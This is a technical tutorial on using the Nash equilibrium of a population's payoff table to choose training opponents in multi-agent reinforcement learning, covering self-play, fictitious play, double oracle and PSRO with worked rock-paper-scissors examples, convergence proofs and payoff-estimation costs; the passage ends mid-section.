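# Nash equilibrium as the rule for choosing opponents in populations of learning agents

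## Games between agents and the problem of choosing opponents

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes to earn more. In a two-player game, the reward also depends on the opponent, so whoever runs the training has to supply opponents. A common approach is to train many programs against one another. One rule for deciding which programs play each other treats the whole collection as a game, computes that game's Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone), and draws opponents with the equilibrium probabilities.

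A policy is a complete rule for playing a game, now usually a neural network. An agent is a player with one policy, and a population is the set of policies trained so far.

The opponents an agent trains with can greatly affect how well it plays against others. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents at laser tag, a grid game in which players score by hitting each other with a beam of light. They repeated the training with different random seeds and then matched agents from different runs. On the smallest map, these agents earned 34.2% less than agents that had trained together, and on the largest they earned 71.7% less. In two other grid games, where the players hardly had to react to each other, the loss was at most 2.2%. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in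 Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, argued that research had concentrated on beating a given set of opponents and had neglected producing useful ones.

### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single table of payoffs to the row player describes the whole game. For rock-paper-scissors:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
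| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

This game is also symmetric, since both players choose from the same list and swapping their choices flips the sign of the payoff. Chess is not symmetric, because White moves first. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) makes such games symmetric by counting two games as one, with each player taking each side once.

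A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each policy, and its support is the set of policies with probability above zero. Against a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, rock earns 0 on average, paper earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and scissors earns −1/4. Paper is therefore the best response, the policy that earns the most against the given opponent.

At a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each move with probability 1/3.

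Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It is what a player would gain by switching to a best response, averaged over the two players. If both always play rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so exploitability is 1. If both play the half-rock mixture, it is 1/4, and at the equilibrium it is 0. Lanctot and colleagues add the two gains and call the sum NashConv, while *StratFormer* (2026), on poker agents that adapt to their opponents, and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) divide the sum by two. In a large game nobody can calculate either number exactly, because finding a true best response means going through the entire game tree. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead train an opponent to attack the policy and report how well that opponent does.

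### The minimax theorem

Suppose one player has to announce a strategy before the other chooses. With single moves this is ruinous in rock-paper-scissors: the announcer always loses. Announcing a mixed strategy need not cost anything. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy),

where A is the payoff table, x and y are the players' mixed strategies, and xᵀAy is the row player's expected payoff. The left side is what the row player can secure by announcing first; the right side is what the row player gets when the column player announces first. Their common value is the value of the game. It is 0 in every symmetric zero-sum game, since neither seat has an advantage.

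An equilibrium strategy is therefore guaranteed to earn at least the value of the game against any opponent, including one never met in training. But it can earn less than a strategy chosen for a particular opponent. Against a player who always chooses rock, the equilibrium mixture earns 0 on average, whereas paper would earn 1. Paper has no such guarantee, however, and loses every time if the opponent plays scissors.

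Equilibria of a zero-sum game are also interchangeable. Daskalakis (2015) proves in the lecture notes *6.891 Games, Decision, and Computation* that any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other, and that all these equilibria give the same payoff. For example, adding a second, identical copy of scissors to the table above creates infinitely many equilibria, because players can split the 1/3 probability of scissors between the two copies in any proportion, but the payoffs are the same whichever equilibrium strategy each player picks. Equilibria of other games may not be interchangeable. If two friends must choose separately between the theatre and a football match, and get nothing unless they end up together, then "both to the theatre" and "both to the football" are equilibria, but both friends get nothing if one follows the first and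 the other follows the second.

Finally, linear programming, the standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, finds an equilibrium. The row player looks for probabilities that make the worst case, z, as large as possible. With r, p and s for the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, the constraints are:

- p − s ≥ z (against rock)
- s − r ≥ z (against paper)
- r − p ≥ z (against scissors)

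Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≥ 3z, so z cannot exceed 0. Setting z = 0 gives p ≥ s ≥ r ≥ p, so all three probabilities equal 1/3.

The same method works for games that are not symmetric. In Daskalakis's example, one candidate campaigns on the economy or society, and the other on morality or tax cuts. If the first candidate chooses the economy, they gain 3 million voters against morality and lose 1 million against tax cuts. If they choose society, they lose 2 million against morality and gain 1 million against tax cuts. The first candidate's linear programme gives probabilities of 3/7 for the economy and 4/7 for society, and the second's gives 2/7 for morality and 5/7 for tax cuts. Each programme can be solved without the other's answer, but both give a value of 1/7 of a million voters to the first candidate. The values match because each programme is the dual of the other, which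 means that the optimum of one bounds the optimum of the other and the two bounds meet.

### Transitive and cyclic games

In some games, one number per player is enough to predict every result. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues call a symmetric zero-sum game transitive if there is a rating f such that policy v earns f(v) − f(w) against policy w. They call a game cyclic if every policy's payoffs average to zero over all opponents, so a policy that beats some opponents must lose to others. Rock-paper-scissors is cyclic because each row of its payoff table sums to zero. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, but Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

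*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses simple arithmetic to split a finite table into a transitive part and a cyclic part. A policy's rating is the average of its row. The differences between ratings form the transitive part, and the remainder is the cyclic part. The paper includes a real cycle among three Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network in 70% of games, the policy-network version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value-network version in 60%. With win rate minus loss rate as the payoff, the ratings are 0.07 for the value-network version, 0.20 for the policy-network version and −0.27 for Zen.

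| Match | Payoff to the first | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value network v. policy network | 0.40 | −0.13 | 0.53 |
| Policy network v. Zen | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Zen v. value network | 0.20 | −0.33 | 0.53 |

The cyclic part is a game of rock-paper-scissors with payoffs roughly half the usual size. In two of the three matches, it outweighs the difference in ratings, so the ratings give the wrong winner.

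The term "cyclic part" can mislead, though. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes games that have no cycle but in which ratings still fail. If the first of three players beats both others 55% of the time, and the second beats the third 95% of the time, the second has a higher row average than the first (0.27 against 0.07) even though the first beats everybody, and the split yields a cyclic part of 0.3. A large cyclic part therefore shows that differences in rating do not explain the results, but finding out whether there is a cycle requires checking the table.

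Actual games mix the two parts unevenly. Czarnecki and colleagues liken them to a spinning top, where height represents skill, width represents the amount of cycling at that level, and the widest part is in the middle. They support this picture with tests on nine games and a proof that cycles can be very long. In a long game, two players can use their early moves to signal which policy each is following, then win or lose on purpose according to any predetermined table of results. Go allows at least 1,000 bits of such signalling, so it contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies. These policies are contrived and mostly weak, and the proof does not establish that games have the spinning-top shape. Cycles also occur in ordinary play. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found them in chess using over one billion records of human games, and found that players have more trouble raising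 their rating at levels where cycles are more common.

### Self-play, and where it goes round in circles

The simplest way to choose an opponent is to use the agent itself. In self-play, an agent trains against a copy of its current policy until it beats that copy. The improved policy then becomes the new opponent, and the process repeats.

Self-play works in a transitive game because a policy that beats the latest one has a higher rating, and therefore beats all the earlier ones too. It also keeps the opponent close to the agent's own strength, whereas a much weaker opponent would leave the agent almost nothing to learn from. Suppose the probability of winning follows the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference in rating. A small improvement then raises the win rate about a hundred times as much against an equal opponent as against one rated 6 points lower, whom the agent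 already beats 99.75% of the time.

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that follows the same procedure and starts with rock learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each new policy beats the one before, which looks like progress, but exploitability stays at 1. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an account of the company's StarCraft II program, describes this as an agent "chasing its tail", forgetting how to beat its earlier versions.

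Smaller steps do not solve the problem. If both players gradually shift their probabilities in whichever direction raises their payoff, they circle the equilibrium without settling on it. Savcı (2026) points out in *GARIP* that the average over time does converge, but that deep reinforcement learning normally keeps the last network, not an average. One way to fix this within self-play is to pull each update towards the running average of past policies. Savcı does this and proves that the last policy then converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium.

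The extent of this problem depends on the game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that self-play provably converges in zero-sum games where both players see everything, such as chess and Go, but may cycle in games with hidden information, such as poker. This is compatible with the gigantic cycles in Go, because a finite game without chance or hidden information has an unbeatable policy when each player plays both sides. There is therefore a best policy to improve toward, even if weaker policies form many cycles.

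### A substitute for the best agent

An obvious remedy is to keep old policies and continue training against them. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It played less and less often against past versions that it kept beating. This doesn't settle how much weight each policy should get. Equal weights give too much influence to strategies that are duplicated in the population. If the population contains two copies of rock, one paper and one scissors, equal weights produce the half-rock mixture from earlier, and a new agent trained against it learns paper, which the population already has.

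In a transitive game, one would train against the best agent. For games with no best agent, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues propose training against the Nash equilibrium of the population. The policies' average results against one another form a payoff table A, which defines a meta-game where each move is the choice of one policy from the population. An equilibrium of the meta-game is any set of weights p with pᵀA ≥ 0 in every column, which means that the mixture ties with or beats every member, as no single policy in a cycle can. If one policy beats all the others, as the first player does in the 55% example, it receives all the weight, and the rule reduces to training against the best agent.

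For the three Go programs, the equilibrium weights are 0.625 on the value-network version, 0.25 on Zen and 0.125 on the policy-network version. The policy-network version has the highest rating but gets the least weight. Its rating comes from beating Zen by a wide margin, but when three policies beat each other in a cycle, each policy's weight is proportional to the payoff in the match between the other two.

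The guarantee covers only policies in the population, not every possible policy in the full game. If the population contains only rock and paper, its equilibrium is to always play paper, which loses to scissors every time. A new agent trained against that equilibrium learns to play scissors, and once it joins the population, the equilibrium shifts to playing each move with probability 1/3. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the training method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced, repeats this process.

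## The training loop, from double oracle to PSRO

PSRO starts with a small population, often a single policy that moves at random, and enlarges it in rounds. Each round of the algorithm that Lanctot and colleagues introduced has four steps:

1. Let every pair of policies that has not yet met play a number of games, and enter the average results in the payoff table.
2. Run a meta-solver on the table. It returns a meta-strategy, which gives the probability of meeting each policy as an opponent.
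3. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the other player's meta-strategy.
4. Add the new policies to the population and go back to step 1.

During step 3, the program draws one opponent at the start of each training game and keeps the opponents' networks fixed. If both players learned at once, each would face a changing opponent, and many learning algorithms would lose their guarantees. With fixed opponents, finding a best response is an ordinary single-agent problem that any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on. The subroutine that searches for a best response is the oracle in the method's name.

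Step 1 takes longer as the population grows. If two players have K policies each and both gain one, the table needs 2K + 1 new entries, so going from 20 policies to 21 means 41 new pairings. A symmetric game needs only one population, and a new policy then has to play only K opponents, because the result of A against B also gives the result of B against A. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline PSRO*, used a single population even for Leduc poker, which has a six-card deck, and Barrage Stratego, a short form of the board game Stratego, although neither game is symmetric. Each policy was given its seat at the start of each game and could play either one. The researchers found this more efficient than training two populations.

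The loop can run for a fixed number of rounds or until new policies gain less than some threshold over the current meta-strategy. The result is the whole population and its final meta-strategy. To play a game, one draws a policy from the population with the probabilities given by the meta-strategy and follows it to the end. The newest policy may play poorly on its own, since it only had to beat one particular mixture of earlier policies.

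### A game with four strategies

McAleer and colleagues describe a game that is small enough to run by hand. It is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy that beats each of the others by 2/5. The payoffs to the row player are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2/5 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2/5 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2/5 |
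| **Fourth** | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 |

The fourth strategy beats every other strategy, so in the only equilibrium, both players always play it. Suppose the population starts with rock, the meta-solver returns a Nash equilibrium, and the oracle returns an exact best response.

In the first round, all the weight is on rock. Paper earns 1 against it and the fourth strategy earns 2/5, so the oracle returns paper. In the second round, as in plain rock-paper-scissors, all the weight moves to paper and scissors joins the population. In the third round, rock, paper and scissors get 1/3 each. All three earn 0 against this mixture, while the fourth strategy still earns 2/5, so the oracle returns it. In the fourth round, the fourth strategy gets all the weight. Nothing earns more than 0 against it, so the loop stops.

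| Population | Equilibrium weights | Best response | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 1 | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | 0, 1 | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Fourth | 2/5 |
| All four | 0, 0, 0, 1 | Fourth | 0 |

Because the game is symmetric, exploitability here is simply what the best response earns.

Adding paper does not lower exploitability. Exploitability falls only when the population holds the whole cycle and can mix its members. Even then, the payoff table does not show that anything is missing, because none of its three strategies can gain against the equal mixture. The oracle finds the gain of 2/5 only by searching the full game.

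The outcome depends on the weights. McAleer and colleagues built this game to show that rectified Nash, a variant of equilibrium weighting, stops at rock, paper and scissors without ever adding the fourth strategy.

### The same loop with other weights

Several older methods differ from this one only in step 2. Lanctot and colleagues write the weights as a list with one entry for each of the K past policies and a final entry for the opponent's policy still in training. The last column of the table below shows what each method adds in the four-strategy game when it starts from rock.

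| Method | Weights | Strategies added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iterated best response | (0, …, 0, 1, 0) | Paper, scissors, rock, paper, … |
| Fictitious play | (1/K, …, 1/K, 0) | Paper, paper, fourth, fourth, … |
| Double oracle | (p₁, …, p_K, 0), with p an equilibrium of the meta-game | Paper, scissors, fourth |

Putting all the weight on the final entry, (0, …, 0, 1), gives independent reinforcement learning, where both players learn at the same time and no past policy matters.

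Iterated best response trains each new policy against only the latest finished one. In a symmetric game, this is self-play. It never finds the fourth strategy, because against any one of rock, paper and scissors, the direct counter earns 1 and the fourth strategy earns only 2/5, so an exact oracle always returns the counter.

Fictitious play gives every past policy the same weight. After rock and paper, the mixture is half of each. Against this mixture, paper earns 1/2, the fourth strategy 2/5 and scissors 0, so the oracle returns paper a second time. The mixture is now one third rock and two thirds paper. Paper and scissors both earn 1/3 against it, and the fourth strategy is the best response, as it is in every later round. The mixture never reaches the equilibrium, however, because rock and the two copies of paper always have some weight. With n policies in the population, counting repeats,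 the exploitability of the mixture is 6/(5n) from the third round on, so it falls below 1/100 only when n exceeds 120.

If the program discarded the second copy of paper, the mixture would stay at half rock and half paper, and the oracle would return paper forever. Neural networks from separate training runs are almost never identical, so this exact failure is unlikely, but it shows that giving distinct policies equal weights differs from fictitious play.

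Despite the figure of 120, fictitious play explores as well as double oracle here. Both add the fourth strategy in the third round, and the Nash equilibrium of either population at that point has an exploitability of 0. The difference comes from the weights used to report the result. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, criticise earlier comparisons for scoring fictitious play with equal weights and double oracle with equilibrium weights, which mixes up how good a population is with how well the final step combines it. They recommend scoring every population with the same solver.

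### From fictitious play to PSRO

Fictitious play began as a way to calculate the solution of a game. George Brown, who worked at the American research institute RAND, presented several such procedures, some meant for digital computers, in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949). His better-known paper on fictitious play followed in 1951. In this method, two imaginary players play the game repeatedly. Each treats the other's past moves as a mixed strategy and plays the best response to it.

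*Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2007) points out that Brown had the players update in turn, so that one of them always responds to the other's latest move, whereas modern textbooks have them update at the same time. *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) proved for both versions that, in every finite zero-sum game, the payoffs the players can secure with their average mixtures approach the value of the game. Robinson added that updating in turn seemed to converge faster in numerical examples. Lloyd Shapley later found a non-zero-sum game with three moves per player in which the averages never settle.

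Fictitious play needs a best response in each round, but Brown and Robinson studied games whose whole payoff table was available. Double oracle came from a problem where the table was too large to write down. McMahan, Gordon and Blum described the problem in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003). A robot tries to reach its goal without being seen by sensors that an adversary has placed and that the robot cannot detect. Each possible route is a row of the payoff table, and each placement of the sensors is a column. Two sensors and 100 possible locations give 4,950 columns, and there are far more routes than that.

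A single best response is still easy to find. If the robot knows the probability of each placement, it can calculate the average penalty for crossing each square of the map and use a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the best route. McMahan and colleagues therefore kept a small table of routes and placements, found its equilibrium by linear programming, and computed the best route against the adversary's mixture and the best placement against the robot's. They added both to the table and repeated the process. The name "double oracle" refers to the two subroutines that find these best responses, one for each player. The same paper also has a version with an oracle only for the robot, which keeps every sensor placement in the table from the start. This version applies Benders' decomposition, a 1962 technique for breaking up large linear programmes.

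On a map of 54 by 45 squares with 32 possible placements, double oracle took 1.9 seconds and 15 rounds, while solving the entire problem as one linear programme took 56.8 seconds. On a map of 135 by 113 squares with 92 placements, double oracle took 18.3 seconds and 30 rounds, while the linear programme took 8,713 seconds, though its software was short of memory in that test. Most of the speed comes from the shortest-path algorithm, which is much faster than a general solver, although searching for best routes still took at least 90% of the running time. The final mixtures also used few routes and placements, so double oracle didn't have to build most of the table.

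Researchers in other fields arrived at related methods. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, trace one such method to research on co-evolution, in which populations of programs evolve by competing with each other. These populations could lose a useful trait and later need it again, the same forgetting that makes self-play cycle through the same strategies. "Nash memory", published in 2003, countered this forgetting by storing the strategies that make up an equilibrium among all those found so far.

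Another line of work began in the early 2000s, when economists and computer scientists studying markets simulated trading strategies against one another and analysed the resulting payoff tables as games. They named this approach empirical game-theoretic analysis. At first people wrote the strategies by hand. In 2009, Schvartzman and Wellman used reinforcement learning to find best responses to the equilibrium of such a table, and the new strategies outperformed the handwritten ones. Wellman and colleagues regard this as essentially double oracle with a learned oracle, so the central combination in PSRO existed eight years before the name, though without deep neural networks.

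Lanctot and colleagues combined these lines of work in PSRO in 2017. They replaced the exact oracle with deep reinforcement learning, estimated the payoff table by simulation, and let the user choose the meta-solver. Wellman and colleagues consider this choice of meta-solver the main innovation. Lanctot and colleagues wanted it because a policy trained only against an equilibrium may do badly in situations that the equilibrium never reaches. PSRO with a Nash meta-solver is double oracle with approximate payoffs and responses, so the theoretical case for it depends on the convergence of double oracle.

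### Why double oracle ends at an equilibrium

Suppose the full game has finitely many policies, m for the row player and n for the column player, and every response is exact. Double oracle starts with one policy for each player and stops in the first round that adds no new policy.

Such a round must occur, because m + n − 2 policies start outside the two populations and every earlier round adds at least one of them. The loop therefore stops by round m + n − 1.

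To see that the result is an equilibrium of the full game, let p and q be the row and column players' equilibrium mixtures in the last round, with probability zero on policies outside the populations. Let A be the full game's payoff table, v = pᵀAq the row player's payoff, and r the best response to q that the row player's oracle returns.

- Because the loop has stopped, r was already in the row player's population.
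- Because p and q form an equilibrium of the meta-game, no policy in that population earns more than v against q. So r earns at most v.
- Because r is an exact best response from the full game, no row policy anywhere earns more than r does. So none earns more than v against q.

The same argument with the players exchanged shows that no column policy can hold the row player below v when the row player uses p. Neither player can gain by switching, so p and q are a Nash equilibrium of the full game. ∎

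Even before the loop stops, the two best responses give bounds on the value of the full game. Let u be what the row player's best response earns against q, and let l be what p earns against the column player's best response. The column player can keep the row player to at most u by playing q, and the row player can secure at least l by playing p, so the value lies between l and u. The gap u − l is NashConv, which is twice the exploitability. In the third round of the four-strategy game, u is 2/5 and l is −2/5, so the gap is 4/5.

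McMahan and colleagues stop the loop when this gap falls below a chosen tolerance. This is more convenient than waiting for a round that adds no new policy, particularly when several policies tie as best responses. An oracle may then return a new policy that earns exactly v, so the population could still grow even though the current mixtures may already be an equilibrium.

### Limits of the proof

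The bound of m + n − 1 rounds is too large to be useful for most games of interest. A policy specifies a move for every situation a player can face, so a player who can face ten situations, with three moves in each, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic policies. In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle has to add every move, because the only equilibrium uses all three. If it adds every policy in a larger game, it takes longer than solving the full table directly. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) shows that the expected number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the game's description, even in games that have an equilibrium in which each player uses a single policy.

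McAleer and colleagues prove a result that explains part of the difficulty. If a population in a symmetric zero-sum game lacks some of the policies in the support of a full equilibrium, at least one of those missing policies does not lose to the population's current equilibrium mixture. If they all lost, the full equilibrium would lose too, because the population's own members can at best tie with the mixture. But an equilibrium strategy in a symmetric zero-sum game never loses on average. A useful policy is therefore always available, but the best response may be a different one. In the four-strategy game, the fourth strategy beats the current mixture from the first round, but the oracle returns paper and then scissors, which have no weight in the final equilibrium.

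A best response can also be a very good strategy to add. Wellman and colleagues reproduce a non-zero-sum game with strategies numbered 1 to 4. Adding them in numerical order produces equilibria with exploitability 3, 4, 5 and finally 0. But the best response to strategy 1 is strategy 4, so double oracle would skip strategies 2 and 3 and reach the equilibrium after one addition.

Experiments don't give a general answer either. In randomly generated games, McAleer and colleagues found that adding best responses to the equilibrium worked better than adding policies at random. But Wellman and colleagues cite a 2010 study of a simple auction that found adding random strategies could speed up the search substantially.

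The proof also requires exact responses. Suppose that in the third round of the four-strategy game a learning algorithm misses the fourth strategy and returns rock. Rock is already in the population and earns 0, so the loop stops with the equal mixture. The estimated gap is 0, although the true exploitability is 2/5. Bighashdel and colleagues give a weaker condition for learned responses. In a finite game, PSRO with Nash weights still converges, given enough rounds, if the oracle always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists. This result does not provide a stopping rule, because a failed search may mean only that training was too short. Some researchers therefore use the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for a mixture that the available training could not improve on.

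## Computing the equilibrium over a population

After each training run, PSRO fills the new cells of the payoff table and calculates weights from the table. In a two-player zero-sum game, filling the table usually takes far more computing than calculating the weights. Errors in the table carry over into the weights.

### Filling the payoff table

In a symmetric game, K policies form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the next policy adds K more. The payoff matrix entry for each pair is an average over m games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the result of one game between evenly matched policies has a standard deviation of 1, so the average has a standard error of 1/√m. A standard error of 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points of win rate, takes 400 games per pair, and 0.01 takes 10,000.

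| Policies | Cells | Games at a standard error of 0.05 | Games at a standard error of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 45 | 18,000 | 450,000 |
| 20 | 190 | 76,000 | 1.9 million |
| 50 | 1,225 | 490,000 | 12.25 million |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1.98 million | 49.5 million |

At 400 games per cell, adding a 21st policy takes 8,000 games, and adding a 101st takes 40,000. One-sided matches need fewer games because their results vary less. If one policy wins 95% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.44, and 76 games are enough for a standard error of 0.05.

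A standard error describes a single cell, but an equilibrium depends on many cells at once, and in a table with thousands of cells a few will be far off by chance. Wellman and colleagues give a formula for the number of games per cell that keeps every cell within d of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ c² ln(2N/δ) / (2d²),

where N is the number of cells and c is the distance between the best and worst possible results. The formula rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. With c = 2, d = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, a population of 20 needs 7,149 games per cell and a population of 100 needs 9,757. The number per cell grows slowly, but the total rises from 1.4 million games to 48 million.

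Such bounds are cautious. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, found Hoeffding's bound unworkable for large games and added a second method that adapts to the data. Even then, their estimates were accurate more often than the theory predicted. In a small auction that Wellman and colleagues use as an example, the theory guaranteed only that 20 simulations per cell would put each estimated payoff within 5.63 of its true value. Yet neither player could gain more than 0.01 in the true game by deviating from the estimated game's equilibrium.

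Games can also be slow to simulate. In one supply-chain simulation that Wellman and colleagues describe, a single run took seven hours of processor time, so 400 runs for one cell of the payoff table would take 2,800 hours. Much of the variation in results came from random customer demand. Researchers adjusted each result for the demand in that run, which cut the number of runs they needed by up to half.

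Another way to save games is to estimate some cells only roughly or leave them empty. Checking that a mixture is an equilibrium requires only the cells that involve a policy in its support. If the support has 5 of 100 policies, that is 485 cells instead of 4,950. Because nobody knows the support beforehand, some algorithms begin with a few games in every cell and then stop sampling the combinations that are unlikely to be part of any equilibrium.

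### The linear programme

Let Aᵢⱼ be the average payoff of policy i against policy j. In a symmetric zero-sum table, Aⱼᵢ = −Aᵢⱼ, and every policy earns 0 against itself. The linear programme looks for weights p₁, …, p_K and the largest possible number z such that:

- p₁A₁ⱼ + … + p_K A_Kⱼ ≥ z for every policy j
- p₁ + … + p_K = 1
- pᵢ ≥ 0 for every policy i

As in the earlier programme for rock-paper-scissors, z is the mixture's worst result against any single policy. Its largest value is 0 in every symmetric zero-sum table, so one can set z = 0 and accept any weights that meet the conditions. Both players can use the same weights, so the second programme needed in the election example is unnecessary here. For 100 policies, there are only 100 unknown weights, and ordinary software finds them in a fraction of a second.

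### Iterative solvers

Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026) observe in *Virtual Double Oracle* that methods of this kind rarely solve the meta-game exactly. These methods usually start from some set of weights and improve it step by step.

Fictitious play, used in the previous section to choose training opponents, can also solve a finished table. The best response is then the best row of the table, so no training is needed. A policy's final weight is the share of steps in which it was the best response.

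Robinson's proof of convergence applies here too, but the general guarantee on speed is very weak. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the error after T steps as roughly T^(−1/(n+m−2)) for players with n and m policies. With 20 policies each, the exponent is −1/38, so halving the error could take about 275 billion (2³⁸) times as many steps. Convergence is often much faster in practice. In the four-strategy game of the previous section, doubling the number of steps halved the error.

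Replicator dynamics comes from evolutionary biology, where it describes how the share of a trait changes with its success. The solver treats each weight as a share of a population and updates it by

new pᵢ = pᵢ × [1 + α(uᵢ − ū)],

where uᵢ is policy i's payoff against the current mixture, ū is the mixture's average payoff, and α is a small step size. Take the half-rock mixture in rock-paper-scissors, where rock earns 0, paper 1/4 and scissors −1/4. With α = 0.4, rock stays at 0.5, paper rises from 0.25 to 0.275, and scissors falls to 0.225. A policy with zero weight stays at zero however well it would do, so the starting weights must all be positive.

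The weights may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the three payoffs always sum to zero, so the three multipliers average 1 and their product is less than 1 unless they are all equal. Each step therefore lowers the product of the three weights. That product is highest at the equilibrium, so the weights spiral away from it. Wellman and colleagues recommend running the solver from several starting points and keeping a second solver in reserve. Lanctot and colleagues used a modified version that keeps every weight at or above a minimum.

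Multiplicative weights replaces the bracket with an exponential. Each step multiplies pᵢ by exp(ηuᵢ), where η is the learning rate, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the weights start equal, a policy's weight is always proportional to exp(η × its total payoff so far). These weights also spiral outwards in rock-paper-scissors, but their average over time approaches an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game.

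The proof uses regret, the difference between what the best single policy would have earned over all the steps and what the solver's mixtures earned. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the learning rate suits the number of steps, regret after T steps with K policies is at most √(2T ln K). When both players use this solver, the exploitability of their average mixtures within the meta-game is at most √(2 ln K / T). For 20 policies, about 2,400 steps guarantee an exploitability of 0.05, and about 60,000 guarantee 0.01. For 100 policies, guaranteeing 0.01 takes about 92,000 steps.

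Those numbers partly explain why many systems stop early. If the cells of the table are accurate only to 0.05, the extra 57,600 steps mostly fit the weights to noise. Some researchers also stop early because they want weights that differ from an equilibrium. Linear programming works only for two-player zero-sum games, while iterative solvers can run on other tables, though without the same guarantee.

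With more than two players, even storing the table becomes difficult. The table for three players with 50 policies each has 125,000 entries. Lanctot and colleagues therefore also tried solvers that update the weights directly from the results of sampled games, without storing a table.

### Choosing among several equilibria

A table can have more than one equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors with two copies of scissors. All of them are equally safe against the existing population, but they can lead to different training. If a population consists of two policies, X and Y, that always draw with each other, every mixture of them is an equilibrium. A new policy that always beats X and loses to Y earns 1 if all the weight is on X, and 0 if the weights are equal.

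Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy. The entropy of a set of weights is

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K),

where terms with zero weight count as 0. It is highest when all weights are equal and falls to 0 when one policy has all the weight. For X and Y, this rule gives each policy 1/2. With two copies of scissors, it gives 1/3 each to rock and paper and 1/6 to each copy. The entropy of these weights is 1.33, compared with 1.10 if one copy receives the whole third. In a purely transitive table, the rule splits the weight equally among the policies that tie for the highest rating.

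A symmetric zero-sum table has exactly one maximum-entropy equilibrium. At least one exists because entropy is continuous and the set of equilibria is closed and bounded. If two different equilibria p and q shared the highest entropy, the halfway point (p + q)/2 would also be an equilibrium, because the conditions of the linear programme are all linear. Since entropy is strictly concave, the halfway point would have a higher entropy than p and q, which is a contradiction.

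An ordinary linear-programming solver can return any Nash equilibrium, not necessarily the maximum-entropy one. In rock-paper-scissors with duplicate copies of scissors, it often gives the full one-third probability to a single copy. Balduzzi and colleagues used such a solver in their main application and only mentioned an algorithm that should find the maximum-entropy equilibrium.

Noise causes a further problem, because the rule splits weight evenly only when the tie is exact. Suppose the two copies of scissors are identical, but the second happens to win slightly more of their games against each other. In the estimated table, the second copy then does as well as the first against every other strategy and also beats the first. The only equilibrium gives 1/3 to the second copy and nothing to the first, however small the difference.

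### When a small error moves the weights

Large jumps can also happen without any copies. Balduzzi and colleagues combine two tables, a cyclic one, C, and a transitive one, T:

| C | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Second** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Third** | 1 | −1 | 0 |

| T | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
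| **Second** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Third** | −2 | −1 | 0 |

In table C, the first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. In table T, the first policy is the best and the third is the worst. In the combined table C + eT, the first policy earns 1 + e against the second and 2e − 1 against the third, and the second earns 1 + e against the third.

If e is below 1/2, the third policy still beats the first and the cycle remains, so the rule used earlier for the three Go programs gives weights of (1 + e)/3, (1 − 2e)/3 and (1 + e)/3. If e is above 1/2, the first policy beats both others and receives all the weight.

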